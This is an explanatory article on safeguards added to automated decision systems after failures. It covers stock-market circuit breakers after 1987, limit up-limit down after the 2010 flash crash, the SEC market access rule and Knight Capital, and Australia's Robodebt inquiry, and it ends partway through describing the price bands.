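# Safeguards on automated decisions that were added after failures

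## What does it mean for a safeguard on an automated decision to arrive late?

Software now makes many decisions that people used to make one at a time, such as when to send an order to a stock exchange or whether a welfare recipient owes money to the state. Governments, regulators and firms put controls on this software, but in several cases, in both stock markets and public administration, they did so only after it had caused serious harm.

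An automated system can do serious harm within minutes. On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital received 212 small orders from customers. Its order router, the program that passes orders on to the exchanges, should have stopped once each one was filled, but a fault kept it sending more. In about 45 minutes it traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. An SEC rule already required brokers to run automatic risk checks on their orders, and most of it had applied to Knight for just over a year. The word "late" needs some care partly because a rule can be in force before the controls it requires are in place, as happened at Knight.

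### Automated decisions and the controls on them

An automated decision is one that software makes, or in effect settles, with no person judging the individual case. The software can be simple. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, which presents a parliamentary committee's findings, quotes official guidance covering systems that range from those calculating a payment from a formula in legislation to machine learning. The committee's own definition is wider than the one used here, because it also includes software that only recommends a decision to an official or guides the official through the facts. The definition used here includes such software only where the official's part is a formality.

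It can be hard to tell from outside whether an official has reviewed an automated recommendation, because one who approves every recommendation on sight leaves the same signature as one who weighs each case. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based only on automated processing if the effect on them is legal or significant. Whether that right applies therefore depends largely on what counts as a human step.

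A safeguard is any control that prevents, limits, stops, reveals or reverses a wrong automated decision. There are roughly seven kinds, and most people encounter all of them in everyday life.

A limit caps what the system may do, such as how much a cash machine pays out per day. A check before an action tests a single decision, as when a banking app warns a customer that the payee's name doesn't match the name on the receiving account. A halt pauses the system when something looks wrong and lets it carry on later. Washing machines pause when the load slumps to one side of the drum, and stock markets use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move by a preset amount. The New York Stock Exchange's current triggers are falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500 index, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. A shutdown keeps the system off until somebody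 decides to restart it. A kill switch, such as the red button at the foot of an escalator, lets a person stop a system at once.

The remaining kinds depend more on people's judgement than on the machine. In human review, a person looks at the individual case, as a border officer does when an electronic passport gate fails to match a face. Notice and appeal involve telling the person affected what the system decided and how to contest it. A speeding ticket from a roadside camera is an example. Auditors check the system's results in bulk and at intervals, much as an inspector tests petrol pumps.

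Public bodies and stock markets rely on different items in this list. Witnesses before the Australian committee asked mostly for human review, notice, appeal and audit. The Australian Council of Social Service wanted reasons for each decision and a reasonable opportunity to challenge it, and the Law Council of Australia wanted people to carry out random audits. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) requires human review for certain high-risk government uses, with risk judged by what is at stake for a person's rights, health or finances. Securities regulators rely more on limits, checks and halts.

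Speed probably explains most of the difference. Nobody can appeal against a faulty share order in the milliseconds before it trades, whereas a benefit decision goes to a named person who knows the facts of the case and may have weeks to answer. Unlike a cap on withdrawals, human review works only if the reviewer has the time and skill to disagree. Peter Leonard, a member of a Law Council committee, told the inquiry that the people in the loop must understand the limitations of what the software gives them.

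A safeguard is late if the responsible body adopts it only after the automated system it governs has caused a serious failure. Lateness refers only to this order of events and does not indicate how well the safeguard works.

### Four dates

A rule has at least four dates: when somebody designed it, when an authority formally proposed it, when the authority adopted it, and when it took effect. Accounts of "reactive" regulation tend to give only one. The dates can be far apart, as they were for the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which applied to Knight.

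The design has no exact date because the idea was not new. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, already had rules and guidance on electronic access to markets, and Nasdaq had its own access rule waiting to take effect, as the law firm Cadwalader noted in *The SEC Publishes Final Rule Regulating Access to Securities Markets*. The SEC formally proposed its rule on 26 January 2010. On 6 May, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered, in what is now called the flash crash. The SEC adopted the rule on 3 November. It became legally effective on 14 January 2011, but brokers did not have to comply until 14 July. Shortly before that day, the SEC delayed part of the rule again, to 30 November, after trade bodies told it that many brokers had no controls of the required type, as it explained in the Federal Register (2011).

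The SEC proposed its market access rule more than three months before the flash crash and adopted it, substantially unchanged, six months after. The crash therefore cannot have prompted the rule's design, though the adoption date alone suggests that it did. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that announced the final rule, cites the crash as a "striking example" of how quickly markets can move. The crash may have eased the rule's passage, but that claim needs different evidence.

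Whether the rule was a late safeguard is open to argument. The SEC did not blame the May 2010 flash crash on brokers' missing controls, but it wrote that trading errors of the kind the rule addresses "occur with some regularity". On that ground, the rule was overdue well before the crash.

A rule can take effect before brokers have to comply with it, and it protects nobody until then. The compliance date is therefore the one that matters, here July 2011 for most of the rule and November for the rest. Planned start dates can also slip. After the flash crash, the exchanges drew up a rule called limit up-limit down, which bars trades in a single stock outside a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge. Davis Polk's *SEC Approves “Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers* (2012), a law firm's note to clients, gave the approval date as 31 May 2012 and the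 planned start as 4 February 2013. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) gives the actual start as 8 April 2013. The rule then ran as a pilot for six years before the SEC made it permanent in April 2019. The safeguard therefore came two, almost three or nearly nine years after the flash crash, depending on whether one counts to its approval, its start or the date it became permanent. A simpler pause on single stocks covered part of the gap.

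Even good newspapers get the dates of safeguards wrong. US markets put their circuit breakers into operation in October 1988, a year after the crash of October 1987, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). *SEC Agrees to Loosen Rules on Circuit Breakers for Stock Trading* (1996), a wire story in the Los Angeles Times, put them in 1990. Another Los Angeles Times article (1996) gave "1989 and 1990", perhaps because its author was also counting a separate curb on computer-driven trades. These small errors turn a delay of one year into two or three.

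### Safeguard lag

Safeguard lag is the time before a safeguard takes effect, counted from either the system's first use or its first known failure. Counting from first use shows how long people were exposed to the system without the safeguard, while the lag after the first known failure shows how quickly the people in charge responded once they had reason to.

Circuit breakers arrived about twelve months after the crash of 1987, but about twelve years after the New York Stock Exchange began taking orders electronically. The starting date of 1976 comes from an investigator's recollection in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. The shorter lag makes the authorities look prompt, but the longer one may be unfair to them, since much of the trading that later alarmed people developed only in the 1980s.

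The first known failure is also open to dispute. Before the crash, critics had blamed index arbitrage for wild price swings on days when futures and options contracts expired. Index arbitrage means buying and selling large blocks of shares and futures to profit from small differences in price. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the New York exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange changed their rules in 1986 to reduce last-minute trading on expiration days. If those swings were the first failure, the circuit breakers came at least two years later, after the exchanges had adopted a different safeguard.

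In public administration, both starting points can be even harder to date. Australia's Attorney-General's Department told the parliamentary committee that it had not yet carried out a comprehensive audit of automated decision-making across the national government, and a government that does not know where it uses such systems can hardly know when it began using them. The date of the first failure depends largely on who has to know of it. The people who receive wrong decisions find out first. An agency that treats their complaints as isolated mistakes may date the failure years later, from a court judgment or a public scandal, which makes its safeguard lag look shorter.

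### General limits and specific safeguards

A general limit caps the damage without anyone having to foresee the cause, while a specific safeguard targets one kind of failure that someone has foreseen or already suffered. The market access rule requires both. Brokers must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, whatever the reason for the orders, and orders that appear erroneous.

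An example in the SEC's release shows how specific and general safeguards differ. Suppose a trading algorithm malfunctions and repeats a $6,000 order, for 300 shares at $20, a thousand times a second. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A specific safeguard that rejects orders priced far from the market price would let every order through if the market price were $20, because each order looks normal on its own. A general limit of, say, $10 million on the broker's total exposure would block further orders after 1,667 of them, in under two seconds, and would do the same if the cause were a typing error or sabotage.

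A specific safeguard can fit better than a general one when its designers have correctly anticipated the failure. The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. Such a comparison would have been well suited to a router that kept sending orders. Knight also lacked a firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders automatically. Specific safeguards are less useful against failures that nobody anticipated. The 1986 rule changes dealt with last-minute trading on particular days, and they were of little help on 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones industrial average fell by almost 23 percent in one session.

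A specific safeguard has to wait until someone has thought of the failure, which is easiest once it has happened. A general limit can be in place on the first day, but somebody has to decide how much loss is too much, and a cap that stops a runaway algorithm will also stop a large trade that the customer wanted. Brokers seem to have found general limits harder to build than specific safeguards. For share trading, the SEC postponed the market access rule's requirements on credit and capital thresholds to November 2011 but kept the July date for the ban on erroneous orders. General limits can also arrive late. A circuit breaker takes no account of why prices are falling, so exchanges could have had one before 1987, but they did not.

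General limits are easier to set on money than on decisions about people, because a broker's exposure is a single number. The nearest equivalent in a benefits office might be a cap on how many adverse decisions a new system may issue before officials check a sample of them.

### The main cases

Officials in the Netherlands, Britain and the US state of Michigan also changed automated systems after public scandals. The table covers the US stock-market cases and Robodebt, Australia's scheme for raising welfare debts automatically. The Australian government had accepted a Royal Commission's recommendation for a consistent legal framework on automation in government services, but it had only just begun consulting on one when the parliamentary committee finished its report. The last column therefore gives no effective date for Robodebt.

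| Automated system | First use | Failure | Safeguard | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic order entry on US stock exchanges | 1976 (New York) | Crash of October 1987 | Market-wide circuit breakers | 1988 |
| High-speed trading in single US stocks | No single year; widespread by 2010 | Flash crash of May 2010 | Limit up-limit down | 2013 |
| Brokers' automated access to US exchanges | No single year; widespread by 2010 | Recurring order errors before 2010; Knight Capital's loss in 2012, after the rule took effect | Market access rule | 2011 |
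| Robodebt, Australia | Mid-2010s | Unlawful debts raised against welfare recipients | Legal framework for automation in government services | Not in effect in late 2024 |

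## What did stock markets change after the crash of 1987?

The main change was the market-wide circuit breaker, which US exchanges adopted in October 1988 in response to the crash. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones industrial average fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent, while a handful of large investors sold by formula. Investigators never agreed on how much of the fall this selling caused. The exchanges could adopt circuit breakers without settling that question, because a circuit breaker halts trading regardless of who is selling.

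### Portfolio insurance and index arbitrage

Both strategies use stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index such as the S&P 500. Futures let an investor trade the whole market in one transaction in Chicago instead of dealing in hundreds of separate shares in New York. They also required less money up front than shares did. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up after the crash under the investment banker Nicholas Brady, calculated that on 19 October a professional investor needed a deposit, or margin, of $7,500 to take a $130,000 position in futures, and about $35,000 to take the same position in shares.

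Portfolio insurance was a way for pension funds and other big investors to stay in a rising market while limiting their losses if it fell. A computer model calculated how much of the fund should be in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. Under a typical model, a 10 percent fall in the market meant selling more than 20 percent of the portfolio. Most insurers sold index futures rather than the shares themselves. Index futures make money for the seller when the index drops, which offsets part of the loss on the shares. Several of the firms that ran these programmes had no authority to trade their clients' shares.

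Index arbitrage linked the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. An index future normally costs slightly more than the shares in the index. If heavy selling pushes the future down to 295 while the shares still cost 300, an arbitrageur can buy the future, sell the shares, and keep most of the difference when the two prices converge. Firms sold the shares through DOT, the New York exchange's automated order system, which could handle a whole basket of stocks at once. The trade closes the price gap, but it also moves the selling pressure from futures to shares.

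The two strategies formed a loop. Insurers sold futures because share prices had fallen. Futures then dropped below the price of the shares, so arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares. Share prices fell further, and the insurers' models then required them to sell again. The formula did not account for whether shares had become cheap. Investors who do consider value can end such a fall by buying, but they need time to work out what a share is worth.

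Portfolio insurance was a borderline case of an automated decision. Software calculated how much to sell, but people placed the orders, and they fell behind. Portfolio insurers covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares. The market fell 10 percent in the three days ending Friday 16 October, after poor trade figures and a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. The task force estimated that insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then and had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see the backlog, and some sold ahead of it, hoping to buy back at lower prices. One client that had followed its adviser's instructions exactly learned over the weekend that it should sell 70 percent of its remaining shares.

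### 19 and 20 October 1987

By the time the New York exchange opened on Monday, almost $500 million of sell orders were waiting in DOT. Many specialists, the dealers responsible for particular stocks, did not open their stocks during the first hour. The published index still used Friday's prices for those stocks, so futures looked much cheaper relative to shares than they were. Arbitrageurs sold shares to profit from a price gap that largely did not exist, got worse prices than they expected, and rushed to buy futures to cover their positions. Prices rallied for about an hour.

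The insurers' selling overwhelmed the rally at around 11:40. By 2 p.m. the Dow had dropped from 2,140 to 1,950, and insurers had sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares in that time. One institution sold nearly $1.1 billion of shares during the day in 13 batches. DOT was running so late that many arbitrageurs gave up, which at first reduced selling in the stock market. But the arbitrageurs had also been buying the futures that insurers were selling. Without them, the S&P 500 future fell 20 points below the index, the gap scared off buyers of shares, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

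On Tuesday the markets came close to shutting down. The New York exchange barred brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account. Between 10:00 and 12:15 the S&P 500 future fell 27 percent. Some clearing houses, which collect money from losing traders and pay the winners, were late with payments, and unfounded rumours spread that the one in Chicago was in trouble. The Chicago options exchange suspended trading at 11:45, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the S&P 500 future trades, did the same at 12:15.

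Over the next 45 minutes the Dow rose 125 points, then slid again when futures reopened. It closed about 100 points up, after several large companies had announced buybacks of their own shares. The Federal Reserve had also promised that morning to supply the financial system with cash. The midday rise was some evidence that a halt could help, though its effect is hard to separate from those of the day's other events.

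### How far program trading was to blame

Program trading means buying or selling whole baskets of shares at once, usually by computer. Index arbitrage is one form, and critics often counted portfolio insurance as another.

The Brady task force blamed a small number of sellers. Portfolio insurers sold futures worth about $4 billion on 19 October, more than 40 percent of futures volume excluding market makers' own dealing, and three of them sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly. In the task force's account, bad news started the decline and formula selling turned it into a crash. The SEC's staff took a milder view in February 1988. According to *10 Years After*, a review by the SEC officials Lindsey and Pecora, the staff thought that futures and program trading had made the fall faster and worse, but did not think futures were the sole cause.

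Nine days after the crash, the CME appointed its own committee of three finance professors and a lawyer. Miller, Hawke and colleagues (1988), in *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, rejected most of the case against futures. They argued that the wave of selling hit New York and Chicago at the same time, and Chicago appeared to lead only because New York's index contained stale prices. They estimated that the insurers' futures sales equaled 20 to 30 percent of all sales on the New York exchange, so other investors must have sold far more. The SEC's staff had noted that insurance and arbitrage made up over 60 percent of volume in S&P 500 stocks in three ten-minute intervals. The committee answered that trades happen one at a time, so any group can reach nearly 100 percent if the interval is short enough.

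CME staff also compared trading by pension funds and broker-dealers with price changes in each quarter-hour of 19 and 20 October, and found no reliable relation. Prices fell about as far in many countries that had neither portfolio insurance nor index futures.

The percentages in this dispute look further apart than they are because both sides counted much the same futures sales but compared them with different totals. The task force used trading in futures, and the committee used the larger total of share sales in New York. The statistical test is weaker than it sounds because a trading day contains only 26 quarter-hours, so the test could easily miss a real effect. It also could not identify people who sold because they expected the insurers to sell. The foreign crashes are probably the committee's best argument, since they show that prices could collapse without any formula selling, but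 they do not show whether the American fall would have been as deep without it.

Both sides agreed that the markets were most chaotic when arbitrage between them stopped, so a ban on index arbitrage, which many brokers wanted, might have made the next crash worse.

Many of the other studies of the crash reached conclusions that favored the institutions behind them, judging by the list in the Los Angeles Times' *Market Reform Ends Up as Only a Minor Tuneup*, from October 1988. The New York exchange blamed speculation in index futures, which trade in Chicago. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, found that futures trading had not worsened the crash. The SEC wanted authority over index futures. The General Accounting Office, which had no market of its own to protect, blamed repeated breakdowns in the New York exchange's computers.

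### From the Brady proposal to the rule of October 1988

Brady's task force recommended five changes in its report of 8 January 1988. It wanted one agency, most likely the Federal Reserve, to oversee the issues that affected more than one market. It also wanted a single clearing system, margins on futures in line with what professionals paid on shares, records of who was trading in every market, and circuit breakers, for which it gave no thresholds.

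The task force expected a planned halt to give firms time to settle up and check that everyone was solvent, and to give buyers time to notice that prices had fallen too far. It also expected fewer investors to adopt strategies that depended on selling huge amounts quickly if they knew in advance that trading might stop. A halt traps people who want to get out of the market, but the task force replied that trading had halted anyway in October 1987, when computers jammed and telephones went unanswered, and that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

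John Phelan, the chairman of the New York exchange, accepted the panel's analysis of the crash but did not endorse the proposed trading halts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel's Crash Analysis*, he said that the markets already had ways to stop trading, such as Chicago's limits on daily price moves and his own exchange's pauses in single stocks when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance. No existing halt covered shares, options and futures together, however, and on 20 October each market had closed or stayed open independently of the others. By October 1988 Phelan was calling the proposal a "worthwhile experiment".

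In March 1988 Reagan set up a Working Group, with members from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, to settle disagreements inside his administration. In May it proposed a one-hour halt in all the markets if the Dow fell 250 points (about 12 percent) from the previous day's close, and a two-hour halt if it fell 400 points (about 20 percent). The Dow had dropped more than 250 points in a day only once.

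The Treasury's George Gould, who chaired the group, explained the choice to a House committee that June. He said in *Testimony of the Honorable George D. Gould* (1988) that the aim was to replace unplanned halts with planned ones without halting trading more often, and that narrow limits that often shut the market would be self-defeating. Robert Kirby, who had served on Brady's task force, thought the thresholds were far too high. "At 250 points, they must be out the window ledge by then," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *'Circuit Breaker' Proposed to Limit Markets' Volatility*. He would have started with a 15-minute halt at 100 points, so that pauses became routine.

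Other critics thought any trading halt would frighten investors and cause sell orders to build up until the market reopened. The board of the National Association of Securities Dealers voted against the plan even after the SEC's chairman argued for it in person, and dropped its opposition only later. The rule began as a pilot in October 1988, nine months after Brady's report.

The more ambitious recommendations had less success. In the Working Group, only the SEC's chairman wanted to raise futures margins to discourage speculation. The others thought existing margins were enough to protect the credit system. (The CME had already raised its own margin on S&P 500 futures from about 7 percent of a contract's value to about 15 percent by that October.) The Working Group proposed to keep meeting instead of having a single agency. A bill to give the SEC authority over index futures, and the Federal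 Reserve authority over their margins, failed in Congress. Clearing improved slowly, and the standard time for settling a share trade did not fall from five business days to three until June 1995.

Program trading continued under a mild restriction. From April 1988, the New York exchange barred program trades from its automated order system on volatile days. Portfolio insurance had shrunk without any rule requiring it, since many clients had lost faith in it. Miller and colleagues described the problem as largely self-correcting.

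Circuit breakers probably succeeded where the other proposals failed because they needed no new law and, at 12 percent, would hardly ever interrupt trading. Common margins, by contrast, would have made futures more expensive to trade every day.

### Thresholds that went out of date

The Working Group had expected the exchanges to review the thresholds every quarter to keep them near 12 and 20 percent of the Dow. The exchanges left them at 250 and 400 points for over eight years while the Dow rose. By July 1996, according to the SEC, a fall of only 4.5 percent would have triggered a halt. The exchanges halved the length of the halts that month and raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points the next year, which barely kept pace with the market.

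| Rule | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points (12%), 1 hour | 400 points (19%), 2 hours | None |
| July 1996 | 250 points (4.5%), 30 minutes | 400 points (7%), 1 hour | None |
| 1997 | 350 points (4.5% that October), 30 minutes | 550 points (7%), 1 hour | None |
| April 1998 | 10%, up to 1 hour | 20%, up to 2 hours or the rest of the day | 30%, rest of the day |
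| Approved 2012 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20%, rest of the day |

The first halt came on 27 October 1997, during a financial crisis in Asia. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54 percent. It had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945, and nobody had considered closing the market on those days. Trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow's loss quickly reached the 550-point trigger, and the market closed at 3:30, half an hour early. The next day the Dow rose 4.7 percent.

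The SEC's staff interviewed the most active firms. None had seen panic selling among its customers before the halt or needed the half hour to sort out its cash. Richard Grasso, then chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, told CNNMoney (1997) that the market had tripled since the rule began and that the two triggers were too close together.

The exchanges moved to percentage triggers in April 1998 and began recalculating the point values every quarter. The SEC (1998) said that the new levels of 10, 20 and 30 percent better matched the rule's original purpose of stopping trading only in a fall of historic size. The SEC had noted in a statement that triggers of 10 and 20 percent would have halted trading in only two market events since 1915, one of them the crash of 1929. The safeguard had taken a year to introduce, and correcting it took almost ten more, which shows that someone has to keep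 such limits in proportion to the market.

The flash crash of May 2010 did not set off these higher triggers because the fall never reached 10 percent. Regulators responded by adding price bands on single stocks and lowering the market-wide triggers, which now use the S&P 500 instead of the Dow. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* cites the triggers' failure to trip in 2010 as background to the change. The new triggers of 7, 13 and 20 percent began as another pilot, and in March 2021 the exchanges were still asking to make it permanent.

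### The four halts of March 2020

The new rule first halted trading at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 reached the 7 percent trigger on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Trading stopped for 15 minutes each time, and the index did not fall 13 percent on any of those days. It closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12 and 5.2 percent, respectively.

Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March the index fell far enough to trigger a halt one second after 9:30, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions. Critics could reasonably question the purpose of a pause when trading had hardly begun. The exchanges considered barring halts so early in the day but decided against it.

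The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator that wrote it, with advice from large trading firms, were judging their own rule. They considered lowering the first trigger to 5 percent but rejected the idea because of the experience with low triggers in the 1990s.

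The trading halts of March 2020 exposed a gap between the Chicago and New York markets, 32 years after Brady's task force had urged the two to act as one. Before each of the first three halts, S&P 500 futures had already fallen 5 percent overnight, the limit below which they could not trade. Investors therefore had no futures price to show how much further shares were likely to fall at the opening. In October 2020 the CME widened the overnight limit to 7 percent and arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares after a halt.

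### Whether halts calm a falling market

A trading halt might cause the selling it is meant to contain. An investor who expects trading to stop after a 7 percent fall, and fears being unable to sell, has a reason to sell at 6 percent. If enough investors do so, their selling brings the fall to 7 percent. Economists call this the magnet effect.

It also appears in theory. MIT's Sloan business school describes a model by the economist Hui Chen and co-authors that compares the same imaginary market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices were generally lower and swung more sharply as the market neared the threshold. But the result depends on the model's assumptions. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out that models in which traders have different information, such as one by Greenwald and Stein from 1991, are more favorable to halts, because a pause gives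 the information time to spread.

The best-documented test of the circuit breakers is still the day in October 1997 when they halted trading. The SEC's staff reconstructed trading in the 30 Dow stocks and ten large Nasdaq stocks, and interviewed the twelve most active brokers and three groups of mutual funds. They found little sign of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as prices near the trigger, before the first halt. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the trigger, then recovered by about 70. Volume did not surge as the trigger approached, and S&P 500 stocks fell by 0.03 percent a minute in the hour and a half before the halt.

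After the reopening, prices fell by 0.10 percent a minute. Nearly all the firms said that the second trigger had drawn prices towards it, which is known as a magnet effect. They could not say whether traders feared the halt itself or the end of trading for the day. The fall also did not steadily accelerate, as would be expected from a magnet effect. The staff concluded only that there may have been one.

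The same interviews showed that firms trading baskets of shares by computer model had not allowed for halts in their models and could not add them in an afternoon, so they kept trading as the models prescribed. A magnet effect requires selling in anticipation of a halt, which these programs were not designed to do, at least in 1997.

Studies of the four trading halts in March 2020 reached different conclusions. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, used detailed records of trades and quotes around the halts. It found that returns on average stabilised and selling pressure eased once trading resumed, and that traders tended to hold back just before a halt rather than rush to sell. The Golub Center looked at prices close to the trigger and thought the falls were large and accelerating. It also reported the New York exchange's response that on three of the four days the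 market settled near the 7 percent threshold for most of the rest of the session.

This evidence cannot show what would have happened without a halt, because halts occur only on days when the market falls sharply. The US rule has also halted trading on only five days in more than three decades, and three of those halts came too soon after the opening to show much about how shares behave on the way down to a trigger. That leaves 18 March 2020, when the market fell for over two hours before the halt, and the two falls to a trigger in 1997. The evidence is consistent with halts doing modest good when the trigger is far away and the pause is short, but it is weaker than the exchanges' conclusion of March 2021 suggests.

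China provides the strongest example of a halt that did harm. After a crash in the summer of 2015, the Chinese authorities introduced a circuit breaker that took effect in January 2016. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both triggers on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

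China's triggers were almost the same as the 4.5 and 7 percent declines that had stopped American trading in October 1997. American exchanges had since abandoned those levels as too low and too close together. China's second trigger was also harsher, because it always ended trading for the day. Anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had to do so before the market fell another two percentage points, which is close to ideal for a magnet effect. Chinese shares fell much further later that month, when the breaker was no longer in force, so it was not the main cause of the slump.

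## How did the flash crash of 2010 lead to price limits on single stocks?

On 6 May 2010 hundreds of US shares and funds briefly traded at absurd prices, but the market as a whole never fell far enough to trigger a circuit breaker. The exchanges had a common rule for halting the entire market but none for halting a single stock. They proposed a single-stock rule within two weeks. In 2013 they began replacing it with limit up-limit down, which confines each stock to a moving price band. The new rule needed changes after a disorderly morning in August 2015, and in January 2023 a fault at the New York Stock Exchange set the price bands of 84 stocks at the wrong levels.

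### The crash of 6 May 2010

Investors were already worried on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, partly about Greece's finances, and at 2 p.m. the Dow was about 1.5 percent below the previous day's close. At 2:32 a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, found that the group used an algorithm that targeted 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

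High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales along with other buyers. As trading volume rose, the algorithm sent more sell orders, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm tries to sell 900 in the next. If traders then raise the count to 20,000 by passing contracts back and forth, it tries to sell 1,800, although no new buyer has appeared. The high-frequency traders did not start the fall, but they probably deepened it by trading ahead of slower firms.

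Shares followed the futures down. The Dow was 3.9 percent below the previous close at 2:42 and 9.16 percent below it at 2:47, a loss of nearly 1,000 points. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and closed down 3.2 percent.

Many single stocks fell much further than the index. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee as chairman of the SEC, Schapiro (2010) described how this could happen. Some active trading firms withdrew when prices fell quickly, perhaps because their models estimated too much risk. Market makers, the dealers who post prices at which they will buy and sell, often had to post both. Those who did not want to trade posted a "stub quote", such as an offer to buy at one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept.

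A market order is an instruction to trade at the best price available, whatever it is. Once the ordinary buyers had gone, a market order to sell could execute at a price as low as a stub quote. Many investors had also left stop-loss orders, which automatically become market orders to sell when a stock drops to a chosen price. One stock opened above $40, traded at a cent, and closed above $40. Procter & Gamble, one of the 30 companies in the Dow, fell by about 36 percent. Some trades went through at $100,000 a share, because there were stub quotes on the selling side too. Schapiro thought a person would probably have stopped such orders, whereas software follows its code regardless of the outcome.

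Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like ordinary stocks, were affected most. More than a quarter of them temporarily lost over half their value. ETFs made up about 70 percent of the securities whose trades the exchanges later cancelled.

After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60 percent away from the last price at or before 2:40. That covered more than 20,000 trades in 326 securities. If a stock's last price had been $40, a sale at $16 was cancelled but a sale at $17 stood. The exchanges chose this cut-off after the event, so nobody could have known it while trading that afternoon. Cancellation also penalised people who had bought while others were selling, because they lost their gains after taking the risk of a further fall.

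### Why no circuit breaker tripped

The Dow fell 9.16 percent, short of the 10 percent fall that would have halted the whole market. A lower trigger might have halted trading, but it would still have depended on an index, which averages its members and can hardly move when one stock falls to a cent. Most of the securities with cancelled trades were also funds outside the Dow.

The New York exchange could slow trading in a single stock. When the price moved far enough, it switched the stock from automatic trading to a manual auction while a dealer looked for more buyers. Other exchanges kept trading the same stock by computer. Some people argued that orders went to those exchanges, where there were fewer buyers, while others believed the slowdown had attracted buyers. Schapiro left the question open, but a pause on one exchange could not stop a stock from falling on the others. The stock,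 options and futures markets had much the same problem in October 1987.

### From a pause to a price band

On the Monday after the crash, SEC chair Mary Schapiro met the heads of six exchanges and of FINRA, the brokers' regulator. The following week, the exchanges and FINRA filed a common rule: if the price of an S&P 500 stock moved 10 percent within five minutes, every exchange would pause trading in it for five minutes. The SEC approved the rule on 10 June, five weeks after the crash. After the 1987 crash, it had taken about a year to approve market-wide circuit breakers.

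The regulators' staffs did not publish their final account of the causes until 30 September. More than 17 million share trades had taken place between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of the crash. The exchanges could introduce the pause before the account was finished because it was a general limit that did not depend on knowing the cause. More specific safeguards came later. In September the SEC approved pilot rules on which erroneous trades the exchanges would cancel. At a meeting that November, according to a transcript published by the CFTC (2010), SEC staff were about to approve rules on stub quotes. The cancellation rules remained a pilot for 12 years. The SEC (2022) approved a permanent version for one exchange, Cboe BZX, in September 2022.

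The single-stock pause responded to completed trades, so at least one bad trade had to go through before it could act, and one mistaken trade could stop trading in a healthy stock. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* noted that the pilot, due to end in December 2010, had been extended to at least 11 April 2011. The exchanges filed their replacement for it on 5 April.

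| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2010 | SEC approves the single-stock pause for S&P 500 stocks |
| September 2010 | Pause extends to the stocks in the Russell 1000 index and several hundred ETFs |
| 5 April 2011 | Exchanges file the limit up-limit down plan |
| 31 May 2012 | SEC approves the plan as a one-year pilot |
| 8 April 2013 | Bands start for large stocks and some funds, except near the open and close |
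| 5 August 2013 | Bands begin to cover all other stocks, and the opening and closing periods |
| 12 May 2014 | Nasdaq finishes introducing the bands for the stocks it lists |
| 11 April 2019 | SEC makes the plan permanent, after six extensions of the pilot |

The last stocks therefore got the full rule four years after the flash crash. In the meantime, the exchanges could also test the design on large, heavily traded stocks, where the bands were least likely to interrupt trading. Small stocks relied on simpler protections during those years.

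### How limit up-limit down works

Central data processors, which combine quotes and trades from all the exchanges, calculate a reference price for each stock. In normal trading this is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The processors update it only when the running average differs from it by at least 1 percent, so the bands do not shift with every trade. The day's first reference price is normally the opening price.

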